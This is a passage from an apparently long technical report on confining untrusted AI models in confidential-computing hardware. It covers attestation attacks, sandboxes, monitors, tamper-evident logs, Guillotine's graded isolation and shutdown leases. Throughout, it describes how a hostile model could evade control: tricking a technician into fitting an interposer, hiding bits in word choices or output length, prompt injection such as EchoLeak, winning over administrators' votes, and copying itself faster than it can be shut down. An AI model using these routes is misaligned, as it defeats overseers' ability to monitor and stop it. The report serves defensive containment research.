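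*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out that NVIDIA's attestation does not show where a GPU is, and proposes using timing measurements to recognise a GPU and its place on the network. However, a state that owns both the GPU and the surrounding network would have many opportunities to interfere with those measurements. Inspectors could instead record each CPU's identifier, seal the servers and return unannounced, though most of the assurance would then come from the seals and visits.

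Both states would also need to trust the chip makers. NVIDIA, Intel and AMD are American companies, so a rival of the United States may suspect that the US government can obtain false signatures or hidden access. If the rival built its own chips instead, the United States would have the same suspicion about those.

### What a model could do without human help

The attacks differ in how much they require from a person.

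| Attack | What it requires | Could a model do it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| TEE.fail, or installing DDRop | Someone to fit a device in a server | No |
| Using a DDRop device already in place | Control of the host's software | Yes, if it has taken over the host |
| Fabricked | Control of the host's boot firmware | In principle, on AMD machines without the update |
| Forging reports with a stolen Intel key | The key and a way to reach the verifier | Yes, once someone has extracted the key |
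| Signing malicious firmware | The maker's signing key | Only by breaking into the maker's systems |

A model inside a CVM would first have to break out onto the host to use the second or third method. The fourth is more worrying because the part that requires a human can be done anywhere and only needs to be done once. An accomplice could extract a key from a privately owned server and pass it on, and the remaining steps would require only ordinary software. A key service that accepts only listed CPUs would reject the resulting reports.

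A model that exchanges messages with staff could recruit an unwitting accomplice by describing an interposer as a diagnostic board and asking a technician to fit it during maintenance. None of the published attacks involved a model doing this, but DDRop's open designs and short installation time make the request easier to carry out than it would have been a few years ago. The hardware has no defence against such a message. A monitor might catch it, and a rule against opening a server at the request of the system it runs might stop the technician from acting on it.

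## Confining the model inside the protected environment

A monitor can catch a model's dangerous request to a technician only if the model cannot bypass the monitor to send it. Confidential computing does not guarantee this. The hardware keeps the host out of the confidential virtual machine (CVM), but software inside can still open a network connection, write to memory it shares with the host, or call the hypervisor. Confining the model therefore requires a second boundary inside the CVM, with a monitor at every exit.

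The outer boundary protects the CVM's contents from the host, while the inner boundary protects everyone else from the workload. Edgeless Systems, a company that sells confidential AI software, calls these two dangers "outside-in" access and "inside-out" leaks. The monitor sits between the boundaries, where neither the host nor the workload can reach it. Attestation lets a remote user check that the right monitor is running.

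A monitor that reads prompts and responses has to run inside a protected environment. NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary*, part of a reference design for running models in CVMs, requires this of every component that can access unencrypted prompts, responses or weights.

Researchers developed most of the designs below to protect customers' privacy. A customer wants to use a company's program without letting the company keep the customer's data, so the program is the adversary, as it is in containment. However, these designs let the customer receive whatever the program puts in its answer, which containment cannot always allow.

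### Ryoan: untrusted code on secret data

*Ryoan* (Hunt, Zhu and colleagues, 2016) applied Intel's SGX enclaves to Lampson's confinement problem. In one example, a customer sends genetic data to the testing company 23andMe, which passes part of the analysis to Amazon. The customer trusts neither company, and either one might work with the owner of the machines.

Each company's program runs in an enclave together with a trusted sandbox, which builds on Google's Native Client. Before starting the program, the sandbox checks its machine code and rejects any code that could reach outside its own memory. The program can then load its databases freely, because it has not yet seen any secrets. Once the customer's data arrives, three restrictions apply:

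- The program can no longer call the operating system. The sandbox provides memory and temporary files inside the enclave instead.
- The length of the output depends only on the length of the input. The sandbox pads shorter outputs and cuts longer ones.
- The program processes each request once. The sandbox then restores the program's memory to its earlier state, so nothing carries over to the next request.

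The ban on system calls reflects Lampson's warning that a program can leak data through its requests to the operating system. For example, a program could encode a genetic marker in the number of bytes it reads from a file.

Ryoan also labels data with its owners, much as Denning's model assigns data to classes. A program that reads Alice's data takes on her label, and only the sandbox can remove that label, which it does when it returns the result to her. A company can remove its own label, and Hunt and colleagues leave each company to keep its own secrets out of its output. An AI service built this way would hide Alice's prompt from the model's owner, but it would not stop the model from revealing its weights to Alice.

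The program can still leak data through how long it takes to finish. If it has to stop after one of eight set durations, it can leak log₂ 8 = 3 bits per request. Erasing its memory between requests keeps these leaks from adding up. Otherwise, an email filter could find a password in one message and leak it a few bits at a time while processing later ones. But if the customer keeps sending the same data, a program with access to random numbers can still leak more of it over time by choosing a bit at random for each request. A fixed duration for every request would close the channel, but the prototype does not enforce one.

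Ryoan slowed image recognition by 27 per cent, email filtering by 48 per cent and translation by 91 per cent. Health analysis took more than five times as long, because each request needed only about a millisecond of work and Ryoan's fixed overhead made up most of the total time. The researchers did not use a GPU, and they partly simulated these results because processors at the time lacked some necessary features.

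Ryoan's rule of one request at a time also works poorly for chat, because the user would have to resend the whole conversation with each message and the model would have to rebuild its key-value cache. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) allows longer computations on data from several parties. An attested manifest in the CVM specifies which participants may access which inputs and outputs.

### Erebor: a sandbox within a CVM

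A CVM contains a whole operating system, which the service provider controls and could use to leak data. *Erebor* (Zhang, Priolkar and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a monitor to restrict both the provider's program and the operating system's kernel.

On an ordinary machine, the kernel can change which memory each program may use. In a CVM under Intel TDX, it can also share memory with the host. Erebor replaces the kernel's instructions for these operations with calls to the monitor. Only the firmware and the monitor load at first, and the hardware measures both. The monitor then scans the kernel and does not load it if it contains any sequence of bytes that would form a forbidden instruction. A feature of Intel CPUs called protection keys keeps the running kernel out of the monitor's memory.

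The monitor gives each client a separate sandbox, decrypts the client's data and places it inside. From then on, the monitor kills the sandbox if the program tries to contact the hypervisor or makes any system call other than the one that passes input and output through the monitor. The monitor pads the output to a fixed length and encrypts it for the client. When the session ends, it wipes the sandbox.

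Zhang and colleagues tested Erebor with a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 that takes up about 5 gigabytes. The model ran 13.2 per cent slower than in an ordinary CVM, the largest slowdown among their five programs. Sandboxes can share a single read-only copy of the weights, which cut the memory needed for eight sandboxes from about 36 gigabytes to 8.

The monitor has fewer than 5,000 lines of code, so experts could realistically review all of it. But Erebor runs only on CPUs, and it doesn't address timing channels or leaks through shared caches. The prototype also omits one of the hardware checks that should protect the monitor, because Linux did not yet support it.

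### Privilege levels inside a CVM

AMD's SEV-SNP offers another way to protect a monitor from the operating system. It divides a CVM into four virtual machine privilege levels (VMPLs). Software at the highest level controls which memory the lower levels may use, so a monitor there can keep working even if an attacker takes over the operating system at a lower level. Intel's TD partitioning similarly lets one part of a CVM supervise virtual machines nested inside the CVM.

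Privilege levels let the monitor run safely, but confinement also depends on what the monitor does. Zhang and colleagues discuss Veil and NestedSGX, which use VMPLs to create an enclave inside a CVM. The operating system cannot read the enclave, but a program in the enclave can still pass data to the operating system. *Rethinking the confidential cloud through a unified low-level abstraction for composable isolation* (2025) describes a CVM for language models that combines an enclave for users' private keys with a sandbox to keep prompts from leaking.

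Cloud customers can't always use VMPLs on their own, because the hypervisor has to help the CVM switch between levels and some cloud providers reserve the highest level for their own software. Frequent switches could also be slow. On Intel hardware, Zhang and colleagues measured 5,276 processor cycles for a call from a CVM to the hypervisor, compared with 1,224 for a call to Erebor's monitor. VMPLs control access to the CVM's memory but not what the GPU computes, so a monitor that supervises the GPU would also need to control the GPU's driver.

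### Sandboxes that include the GPU

Edgeless Systems has built a sandbox for serving models on GPUs. The sandbox runs inside a CVM and contains inference software such as vLLM. It uses a version of Google's gVisor, which handles a program's system calls itself instead of passing them to the operating system. According to the company, the inference software can communicate only with the GPU and an encryption proxy. The proxy decrypts each request, forwards it to the sandbox and encrypts the response for the user.

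Users can check the CVM's operating system, which hosts the sandbox, through attestation, but they can't check the inference software this way. The company argues that the software changes too often for regular review and that the sandbox makes review unnecessary. Pattern Labs and Anthropic instead rely on an audit of the code that handles the weights. The sandbox is the more practical choice for fast-changing software, but users then have to trust gVisor, the proxy and the GPU driver. Babcock and colleagues singled out the driver as a weak point. The inference software needs access to it, so a flaw in the driver could allow an escape from the sandbox.

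Data can also leak between users through the permitted exit. One copy of the inference software usually serves many people and keeps track of which data belongs to whom. In *Here is a GIFT*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) exploited a known flaw in an old version of vLLM to make every request use the first user's key-value cache. When two simulated users, Alice and Bob, introduced themselves at the same time, both received a reply that began "Hello, Alice!" An encryption proxy would not have helped, because it would have encrypted Alice's data for Bob.

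Their solution, GIFT-CC, moves the inference software out of the protected environment and leaves a small monitor in the CVM with sole control of the GPU. The user's device splits the prompt into tokens and encrypts them, which also avoids the leak from the tokenizer that TDXRay exploited. The inference software schedules the work without being able to read the tokens. A request then goes through four steps:

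1. The inference software asks the monitor to run a particular GPU program on particular data.
2. The monitor checks that the program is on a list drawn up in advance.
3. Using a rule prepared for that program, it works out whose data the program will read and where the results will go. If the program would mix two users' data, the monitor refuses to run it.
4. When the results leave the GPU, the monitor encrypts them with their owner's key.

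This is practical because language models use a small set of predictable GPU programs. Shi and colleagues covered the common models with rules for 29 families of programs, though they had to write the rules partly by hand. The list also stops a hostile library from running its own GPU program.

On one H100, GIFT-CC reduced throughput by at most 6.7 per cent compared with an unprotected system. The loss reached 10.7 per cent with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens for a larger one to check. Without speculative decoding, GIFT-CC was at most 2.4 per cent slower than the same software in an ordinary protected environment, so confidential mode caused much of the loss. The monitor has 5,600 lines of code, compared with 146,000 in vLLM and 2.4 million in PyTorch, though it presumably still relies on NVIDIA's much larger driver.

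| Design | Main trusted software | Measured cost | Covers a GPU? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ryoan | Sandbox in each enclave | 27 to 419% slower | No |
| Erebor | Monitor of under 5,000 lines, boot firmware | 4.5 to 13.2% slower | No |
| Privilege levels | Monitor at the highest level | Depends on how often software switches levels | Not by themselves |
| Edgeless Systems | Small operating system, gVisor, proxy, GPU driver | None given in its description of the design | Yes |
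| GIFT-CC | Monitor of 5,600 lines, GPU driver | Up to 6.7% less throughput, or 10.7% with speculative decoding | Yes, one H100 |

### A complete arrangement for a language model

Suppose a laboratory wants to offer a chat service with a model it doesn't fully trust. It could combine these designs as follows:

1. A key service releases the weights only to a CVM whose measurements include the approved monitor.
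2. The CVM has no network device. Messages reach the host through a single buffer that only the monitor can write to.
3. The inference software runs in a sandbox and can contact only the monitor, which runs approved GPU programs for it.
4. Every answer is a list of up to 1,000 token numbers. The monitor rejects anything else, pads the list to full length, encrypts it for the user and sends it at a set time.
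5. The monitor counts the tokens it releases and stops at a limit.
6. The monitor records every request and answer in a log.

The padding hides the answer's length from the host. Without it, the model could send the host about 10 bits per answer (log₂ 1,000) by choosing a length from 1 to 1,000 tokens, even though the host cannot read the text. Padding each answer to one of four lengths, rather than to a single length, would waste less capacity but let the model send 2 bits per answer. Because each answer is sent at a set time, users could not watch it appear word by word unless the monitor released tokens at a steady pace.

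Tampering with the log has to be detectable, so *KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) links the entries in a chain of hashes. The chain works like the register in runtime measurement but also includes each entry's number. The CPU signs a report containing the final value. If an operator later deletes, changes or reorders an entry, recalculating the chain will give a value different from the signed one.

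However, a full log conflicts with privacy. NVIDIA's reference design keeps prompts and responses out of logs, and NVIDIA lets the data owner decide what the operator may record. The monitor could encrypt the log and give the key to an outside investigator. But the investigator would receive everything the model had tried to send, including blocked messages, so a hostile model could use the log to get messages out of the protected environment.

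| Part | Status |
|---|---|
| CVM with a confidential GPU | Commercial product |
| Sandbox limited to a GPU and an encryption proxy | Built by Edgeless Systems |
| Small monitor with sole control of the GPU | Research prototype (GIFT-CC) |
| Fixed-length output | Research prototypes (Ryoan and Erebor) |
| Log with a hardware signature | Research prototype (KNOX) |
| Hardware limit on total output | Proposal (RAND) |
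| All of these in one system | Proposal |

This arrangement would give much stronger grounds for assuming that every software-controlled exit passes through a monitor. Timing and memory channels would remain, so the laboratory should also give the model its own server.

### What a permitted answer can carry

The last premise of the argument for containment is that whatever the monitor lets through is acceptable. A useful answer depends on information inside the boundary, so releasing the answer declassifies some of that information. Shi and colleagues avoid writing declassification rules by encrypting each result for its owner. This is enough for Alice's prompt, because she already knows what she wrote, but not for secrets she has no right to see, such as the model's weights or a password in the operator's instructions.

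Each token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 16.6 bits, as calculated earlier, so a 1,000-token answer can carry at most about 16,600 bits, or 2 kilobytes. The table compares this limit with the size of four things a model might send.

| Content | Size | Share of the permitted output |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of the 5-gigabyte Llama 2 model | 40 billion bits | About 2.4 million full answers |
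| Random password of 12 keyboard characters | 79 bits | Five tokens |
| Harmful instruction of 20 tokens | At most 332 bits | 2% of one answer |
| Choice between "yes" and "no" | At most 1 bit | One token |

The limit protects the weights well only if it covers all users together. If it instead allowed each account 100 answers a day, a thief with one account would need about 66 years to copy the 5-gigabyte model. A thief with 10,000 accounts would need less than two and a half days.

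No practical limit would protect the password. The monitor could search each answer for the password, but the model could encode it. If an answer has 100 places where either of two words would sound natural, the model's word choices could carry 100 hidden bits, more than the password's 79, in text that looks ordinary. A trusted program could reword every answer to disrupt the encoding, but this could introduce mistakes.

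Another weakness of limiting the number of bits is that a harmful instruction can fit within the limit. As the bridge example showed, even one bit can do harm, because the harm depends on what the recipient does with the message. A limit of 16,600 bits also leaves plenty of room for a program with a hidden flaw, which an engineer might install.

A fixed format gives stronger protection when the operator can list every possible answer and accept the consequences of each. A model that sorts letters among four departments has only four possible outputs per letter, or 2 bits, and the worst it can do is send a letter to the wrong department. Operators can't make such a list for software, medical advice or research, because they ask the model for answers they don't already have. A person or another system then has to judge the content of those answers.

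### Agents and their tools

An agent's tools give data more ways to leave the protected environment. A web search, for example, sends text to an outside company. A 20-token query can carry up to 332 bits, so fifty such queries can carry as much as one 1,000-token answer. Encrypting the final answer for the user does not protect the queries.

Forough and colleagues point out that a protected environment can enclose an agent's model, memory and passwords, while the services the agent uses usually remain outside. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) presents Omega, a platform that isolates agents, models and user data from one another and secures communication with tools. A monitor can check what an agent sends to an outside service, but it cannot control what the service does next.

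Tools also bring in text that may contain hostile instructions. Forough and colleagues cite EchoLeak, a 2025 attack in which one malicious email could make Microsoft Copilot send out sensitive data without the user doing anything. Keeping the host out of the machine would not have stopped this, because the data left through the assistant's own functions.

KNOX deals with such attacks by fixing the agent's actions in advance. A planner model reads the user's request and lists the expected tool calls in order. An executor model then carries out the task and reads the outside material. A monitor allows a call only if the tool, its parameters and its place in the sequence all match the plan. If the executor tries to forward the user's emails because of an instruction in a web page, the monitor blocks the call because it is not in the plan. Linux security features also restrict the files and system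 calls that each tool can use.

An action can match a plan and still be unacceptable. Duddu and colleagues give the example of a hospital's agent that sends a patient's test results to an insurer for payment. If the recipient were a marketing company, a different legal rule would apply. KNOX uses another language model to assess such cases against the text of privacy laws. The researchers acknowledge that they can measure this model's accuracy but not prove it.

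KNOX runs on Intel TDX and an H100, and attestation added less than 1 per cent to the running time. The experiments used simulated tools that returned placeholder responses, so the results are weak evidence of how well the plans would work with real services. The hardware's report also does not directly confirm that the Linux restrictions were in force, a gap the researchers leave for later work.

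The bigger problem for containment is that KNOX assumes the planner and executor come from trusted sources and the attacker controls only the outside material. If an untrusted model wrote the plan, it would be setting its own permissions, so the operator would need a trusted model or a person to write it instead.

Even a trusted planner cannot specify everything. Suppose a user asks an agent to read product reviews and email a summary to a colleague. Before the agent reads the reviews, the planner can fix the recipient but not the text of the summary. The plan has to leave that text open, and each token of it can again carry up to 16.6 bits.

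## Inspecting and stopping the model

When an agent's plan does not specify the text of an email, a monitor that checks outgoing data can examine only that text. An overseer, the person or organisation responsible for watching a model, may want more evidence that could help explain the model's behaviour, such as its written reasoning, the code it has run and the activations behind each word. Confidential GPU mode hides this evidence from everyone outside the confidential virtual machine (CVM), possibly including the overseer.

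### What an overseer cannot see

NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists debugging tools attached to a workload among the threats that confidential computing blocks. Customers want this protection because an administrator with a debugger could copy their data. But an administrator who suspects that a program is misbehaving would normally use the same tools to investigate it.

The document assigns roles to seven parties, from the model provider to the end user, but none of them is responsible for monitoring the model. The machine's operator is not allowed to see unencrypted memory, and the model provider, who probably knows most about how the model should behave, is not allowed to see the operational logs.

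Confidential mode also prevents software inside the CVM from profiling GPU programs. Asad and Grunseid could still trace the system calls that the CPU's software uses to send commands to the GPU, but they had to put the GPU into a debug mode to time individual commands.

An overseer can't use developer mode to inspect a running service, because changing modes requires a reset that erases the GPU's memory. According to NVIDIA's release notes for Hopper, a GPU in developer mode also fails attestation, so a properly configured key service would not release the weights to it.

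### The argument that confidential GPUs hinder containment

In *Sovereign Agents*, Hu and Rong (2026) examine AI agents on decentralised networks, where independent operators rent out their machines. They write that an operator who hosts a protected workload "literally cannot know what computation they are hosting". In their account, only the code inside the protected environment can observe the agent, and that code is the agent itself.

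The same worry applies to an ordinary data centre. As an argument, it has three premises:

1. An overseer can contain a hostile model only by reading its internal state.
2. In confidential mode, only software inside the CVM can read that state.
3. The overseer's tools run outside the CVM.

Therefore, an overseer cannot contain a hostile model in confidential mode.

Containment does not always require reading the model's internal state. A model that can only sort letters among four departments stays within its limits whatever its activations contain. Reading that state matters more when the model writes free text, because a monitor that reads only the text can miss a message hidden in the choice of words.

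With few exceptions, only software inside the confidential environment can read the model's state. The host can still measure the timing and size of transfers, and the TDXRay attack recovered most of a prompt from memory accesses. An overseer could hardly rely on these leaks, because developers are trying to close them and a hostile program could change its memory accesses to mislead whoever is watching.

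The argument is weakest about where the overseer's tools must run, because the overseer can put a monitor inside the boundary. The hardware measures the monitor along with the other software, and the key service releases the weights only if the monitor is present. The operators Hu and Rong describe could also use attestation, by refusing to host any CVM whose report lacks an approved monitor. They would then know which program they were hosting, but not what the agent was doing with it.

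Duddu and colleagues apply this reply to regulators with KNOX, which checks an agent's actions against a plan. The European Union's AI Act requires each member state to set up at least one regulatory sandbox, where developers test AI systems under supervision before selling them. The Act also protects the developers' trade secrets. KNOX therefore keeps the model in a CVM and gives regulators a signed record of the model's actions and the monitor's verdicts. Regulators in several countries can check the same record without seeing the weights or having to trust one another.

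An inside monitor, however, collects only the evidence its programmers chose to collect. An investigator with a debugger can follow an unexpected lead, for instance by examining memory that nobody had thought important. With a sealed CVM, the investigator would have to write a new monitor, get it approved and restart the machine, which erases the evidence. The approved software could let investigators log in and inspect the machine, but anyone who stole an investigator's credentials could then read the weights and the users' prompts.

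### The cost in trusted code

Everyone who relies on the monitor has to trust its code, and the model's software can attack a monitor that shares its CVM. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026), from Imperial College London and Microsoft, puts the monitor in a second CVM instead. It uses Arm's version of confidential computing.

The agent's CVM has no usable network or storage device of its own. It shares memory only with the monitor's CVM, which opens connections and files on its behalf. The agent also receives fake passwords, and the monitor substitutes the real ones in approved requests. Even if the agent takes over its entire operating system, it still has to go through the monitor to reach the network or files.

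Airlock also protects its log against a later break-in. The monitor sends its records to an outside ledger that accepts new entries but never changes old ones, and it opens a new encrypted web connection only after the ledger has recorded the connection. An intruder who took over the monitor could hide at most the last few seconds of other activity, such as file accesses.

Abdollahi and colleagues added about 12,600 lines of code across the firmware, the operating systems and the monitor. Some of this code runs on the untrusted side, but the trusted side also includes a whole Linux kernel, so the monitor is much harder to review than the 5,000-line monitors in Erebor and GIFT-CC.

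The slowdown was modest. Twelve agent tasks, each run six times, took 91.4 seconds on average instead of 85.7, and 95.0 with the outside ledger. The agent spent most of that time waiting for the model, so extra work on the local machine added little to the total. Bulk data moved between the two CVMs at less than half the speed of a connection within one CVM. These figures are approximate because no commercial processor with Arm's technology was available, so the researchers used a development board that imitates it in software.

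Airlock lets an overseer see an agent's connections and files but not the model. In the tests, the agent called OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol over the internet, so the weights and activations were on OpenAI's servers. To read activations, a monitor needs access to the GPU that runs the model.

Suppose the model has 80 layers and the monitor copies 8,192 two-byte numbers from each, or 1.3 megabytes per token. Asad and Grunseid measured 7.2 gigabytes per second for encrypted copies of one megabyte. At that rate, copying the data for each token takes 0.18 milliseconds, which is tolerable for a slow stream of output. But a prompt of 30,000 tokens would produce 39 gigabytes of activations, which would take about four seconds to copy even at the top speed of nearly 10 gigabytes per second. The monitor could avoid the copy by running its check on the GPU, but it would then share the GPU's memory with the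 software it is supposed to watch.

### The cost in privacy

A monitor inside the boundary reads everything users write, but some services promise that nobody can read it. For example, *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* cites Meta's assurance that not even Meta can read the messages people send to its AI through WhatsApp.

The hardware does not block or limit such monitoring. NVIDIA lists logging by the application itself among the things that confidential computing does not prevent. A company can promise that its monitor releases only certain information, however, and outsiders who have the source code can use attestation to check that promise.

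How much privacy users lose depends on what the monitor does when it flags a conversation. If it only blocks the answer, no one outside the boundary learns what the user wrote. If it reports one of eight categories of misuse, each report reveals at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits about the conversation. If it sends the conversation to a staff member, the user loses all privacy for that conversation, even if the monitor was wrong.

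On a service with ten million conversations a day, even a monitor that wrongly flags only one in 10,000 would send 1,000 innocent conversations to staff every day. If an overseer never sees any conversations, though, nobody can tell whether the monitor's alarms are justified.

### Guillotine: a machine built for inspection

*GUILLOTINE* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) starts from the overseer's perspective and treats the deployed model as the attacker. The model might study its sandbox to find a way out, manipulate technicians, or try to improve itself without limit. The paper, presented at a workshop on operating systems, proposes a design but includes no prototype or measurements.

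On an ordinary machine, a hypervisor and its virtual machines take turns on the same processor cores, and a program can learn about the hypervisor from the traces it leaves in shared caches. Guillotine gives the model and the hypervisor separate cores with separate memory. A hypervisor core can pause a model core, read and change its memory, run it one instruction at a time, or cut its power, but a model core has no physical connection to the hypervisor's memory.

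The model cannot operate any device directly, and the design counts the GPU as a device. Each request goes through four steps:

1. The model's software writes the request into memory that it shares with the hypervisor.
2. It sends a signal to a hypervisor core, which limits how many signals it accepts so that the model cannot overwhelm it.
3. The hypervisor core examines the request and, if it is acceptable, operates the device.
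4. The hypervisor core puts the result into the shared memory and signals the model core.

The hypervisor can therefore log every input and output, along with the model's intermediate states. It passes these records to a misbehaviour detector, which the design does not specify. Mickens and colleagues suggest several options, including a detector that could filter suspicious prompts or harmful answers, and one that could watch the model's internal computation and alter or stop it when it enters a dangerous region.

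The hypervisor also prevents the model from creating new executable code in memory, to make it harder for the model to rewrite itself. However, an interpreter that is already loaded, such as Python's, can still run new scripts, because the processor treats them only as data.

Before anyone loads a model, a control console also uses attestation to check that the machine has genuine Guillotine hardware and an approved hypervisor. Mickens and colleagues want experts to prove mathematically that the hypervisor's code is correct, which is more realistic for a small program. They also want inspectors to visit in person and look for hardware that a technician may have added at the model's request.

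### Six levels and seven administrators

Guillotine can tighten the model's isolation in stages:

| Level | What happens | How the model could return to service |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | The model uses its approved connections | Already in service |
| Probation | The hypervisor restricts inputs or outputs, or logs more | Administrators relax the restrictions |
| Severed | The model loses all connections, but its cores stay on so that the hypervisor can examine them | Administrators restore the connections |
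| Offline | All cores lose power, and switches disconnect the cables | Administrators reconnect them |
| Decapitation | The cables are physically damaged | Technicians replace them |
| Immolation | Fire, flooding or another means destroys the machines | It cannot on that hardware |

The "severed" level is the most useful for an investigation because it stops the model from affecting anything outside while preserving the state that an overseer wants to read. Confidential GPU mode has no equivalent, because a host that cuts the CVM's connections still cannot read the state inside it.

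Seven administrators share control. Loosening the isolation takes five votes, and tightening it takes three. If a model has won over four administrators, it cannot loosen its isolation, and the other three can still tighten it. If it wins over a fifth, it has enough votes to loosen its isolation, and the remaining two administrators are too few to tighten it.

If the model had a 10 per cent chance of persuading each administrator independently, it would win over at least five about once in 5,700 attempts. Colleagues who hear the same argument do not decide independently, so the real protection is weaker. The low threshold for tightening is also dangerous because the paper sets no higher one for destruction. Three administrators who were mistaken, or bribed by an outsider, could order the destruction of a data centre.

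The console and the hypervisor cores also exchange regular signals, called heartbeats. If either side stops receiving them, the machine goes offline, so a model that attacked the console would shut itself down.

### Objections to the design

The most detailed criticism is *Rethinking AI Hypervisors for Modern ML Workloads* by Edera, which sells hypervisors for AI workloads and so has a commercial interest in the subject. Edera liked the idea that a hypervisor for one model can be much simpler than a general one, but doubted most of the rest.

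Edera expects a bottleneck if every exchange with a GPU passes through a hypervisor core. A rough calculation supports this. In Asad and Grunseid's simplified model, producing the next token takes 181 commands and 2.6 milliseconds on an ordinary machine. In Airlock, a signal and its reply between two CVMs took 9.9 microseconds. If each command to the GPU needed such a round trip, the round trips would add 1.8 milliseconds per token, increasing the total time by about two-thirds. Recording all 181 commands as one CUDA graph would remove nearly all of this delay, but the hypervisor would have to check the whole recording before approving it.

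Guillotine gives a detector excellent access to evidence but doesn't specify how to interpret it. Mickens and colleagues accept that the best detector depends on the model. Edera argues that this undermines the aim of a general containment system, because each new kind of model may need new monitoring. The objection applies equally to a monitor inside a CVM.

**Permitted channels.** An agent that manages servers or writes software can do harm with the access its operators have given it. It could also influence people with convincing emails. Guillotine inspects such messages, but someone still has to recognise the harmful ones. A reader commenting on *Regulating AI Behavior with a Hypervisor* (Schneier, 2025), a short notice of the Guillotine paper, also raises the problem of hidden messages.

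Edera considers burning down data centres closer to science fiction than to engineering and questions whether the threat is realistic. The need for a strong sandbox has since become harder to dismiss. In November 2026, Abdollahi and colleagues cited agents that had escaped from containers and virtual machines. Destroying a data centre, however, achieves little more than cutting its power, unless the switches have failed or somebody intends to turn the machines back on.

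Guillotine and confidential GPU mode both rely on isolated hardware and attestation, but they protect opposite parties:

| | Guillotine | Confidential GPU mode |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | The model | The host and its administrators |
| Who may read the workload's memory | The hypervisor, after pausing the model's cores | Software inside the CVM, but not the host |
| Device access | Only through the hypervisor, even for the GPU | The CVM controls the GPU directly |
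| Side channels | Separate cores and caches keep the hypervisor's activity from the model | Performance counters are off; most other side channels are outside the threat model |
| Shutdown | Votes, alarms or a lost heartbeat can trigger it, up to physical destruction | The host can stop the workload, but nothing obliges it to |
| Status | Proposal | Commercial product |

Confidential computing is moving towards TDISP, which lets an approved GPU read a CVM's private memory directly. But Guillotine forbids this direct access because its hypervisor has to inspect each exchange.

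A chip could in principle combine the two, though nobody has built one. It would have one set of cores for the model, another for an attested inspector, and memory for both that the host cannot read. Users would still have to accept an inspector that can read all their prompts.

### Stopping a protected workload

Stopping a model is technically easier than inspecting it, because confidential computing does not guarantee availability. NVIDIA notes that the machine's operator can still cut the power, block the network or refuse to start the CVM. Under Airlock, the host can likewise delay or suppress the agent's execution.

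The host's power to stop the model helps containment, like the landlord's control of the electricity in the sealed-room example. The host can stop even an agent whose creators have deliberately locked themselves out of it. Nous Research's *Setting your pet rock free* describes such an agent, which ran in an Intel TDX virtual machine. The machine's administrators could not inspect or influence the agent, but they could still shut it down.

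The host has several ways to intervene, and they differ in what they leave behind:

| Action by the host | Effect on the model | Effect on the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Block the network | It can keep computing but cannot reach anyone over the network | Memory stays intact but hidden from the host |
| Pause the CVM's virtual processors | The GPU finishes the commands it already has, then waits | The same, but a monitor in the same CVM also stops |
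| Shut down the CVM and reset the GPU | It stops completely | The contents of memory are lost |

Operators must therefore choose between stopping the model quickly and learning what happened. A monitor that sends its log outside as it works, as Airlock's does, makes the choice easier. Putting the monitor in its own CVM should also let the host pause the agent while the monitor keeps running.

Knowing when to stop the model is the harder problem. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that an automatic kill switch works only if someone has foreseen and specified the event that triggers it, which is often impossible when an agent is in an unfamiliar situation. According to the article, rollback, which returns a system to an earlier state, has similar limits. It works only if a safe earlier state exists, and it cannot recall an email or a payment that has already been sent.

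A host that cannot inspect the model has to rely on outward signs, such as network traffic, or on alarms from the monitor. It can pause the model on weak evidence if the pause would cause little disruption. But when a hospital or a power company depends on the model, pausing it over a false alarm can do harm, so operators will hesitate.

Shutdown also depends on a host that is willing and able to act. In its threat model, NVIDIA trusts the operator to keep the service available, but containment requires trusting the same operator to turn it off. An owner who profits from the model may refuse, and a model that has broken out and taken over the host's software could ignore a command sent through that software. A power switch that no software controls would still work after such a takeover, but it would not help if the owner refused to use it.

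### Why withholding the key is not enough

An overseer who does not control the host might try to stop the model by withholding the key through the key service. This prevents the next start, because a new CVM cannot decrypt the weights, but it does not affect a copy that is already running. The weights stay in the GPU's memory once loaded, as Asad and Grunseid note, so the model does not need the key service again until someone restarts the machine.

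The overseer could close this gap with a lease, similar to Guillotine's heartbeat. The monitor in the CVM would request a new signed permission at regular intervals. If none arrived in time, it would stop the model and wipe the weights. The monitor would need a clock that the host cannot slow down, and control over the GPU that the model's software cannot override.

The length of the lease determines how much the model can still do after the overseer decides to stop it. In one test by Asad and Grunseid, a server with eight GPUs in confidential mode produced 5,717 tokens per second while handling 128 simultaneous requests. With a ten-minute lease, that server could produce another 3.4 million tokens before it stopped. A ten-second lease would cut this to about 57,000, but a ten-second outage of the permission service would then shut down every model that depended on it.

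Leases and power switches can't stop a copy running on someone else's machine. Hu and Rong argue that on a decentralised network no single party may be able to end an agent, since each operator controls only part of the hardware. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a race in which an agent persists if it starts new copies faster than others can shut them down. Key release can prevent this as long as the weights exist only in encrypted form and the key service approves few machines. The number of active leases then shows how many copies are running. A thief who has obtained the unencrypted weights can run as many copies as the available hardware allows, without a lease.

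## Real cases: private AI services and the containment failures of 2026

Apple, Google and Meta all run AI services designed to hide users' requests from the companies' own staff. In 2026, AI laboratories had to deal with models that escaped their test environments and got into other organisations' systems. This section examines what protected accelerators do in the private services and what the same hardware would have done to contain the escaped models.

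### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

When a request is too demanding for the model on an iPhone, the phone can send it to Private Cloud Compute (PCC), which Apple introduced in 2024 on servers with its own chips. In June 2026 Apple extended PCC to Google's data centres. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the new servers combine NVIDIA GPUs in confidential mode with Intel CPUs that run TDX and Google's Titan security chip. The GPUs, which NVIDIA says are Blackwells, handle Apple's hardest tasks, including complex reasoning and agents that use tools.

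Apple makes five promises about PCC. The service uses a request only to answer it and keeps nothing afterwards. Technical measures enforce the promises, so users don't have to rely on company policy. Nobody has special access to a running server, and an attacker cannot single out one user without attacking the whole system. Outside researchers can verify these claims.

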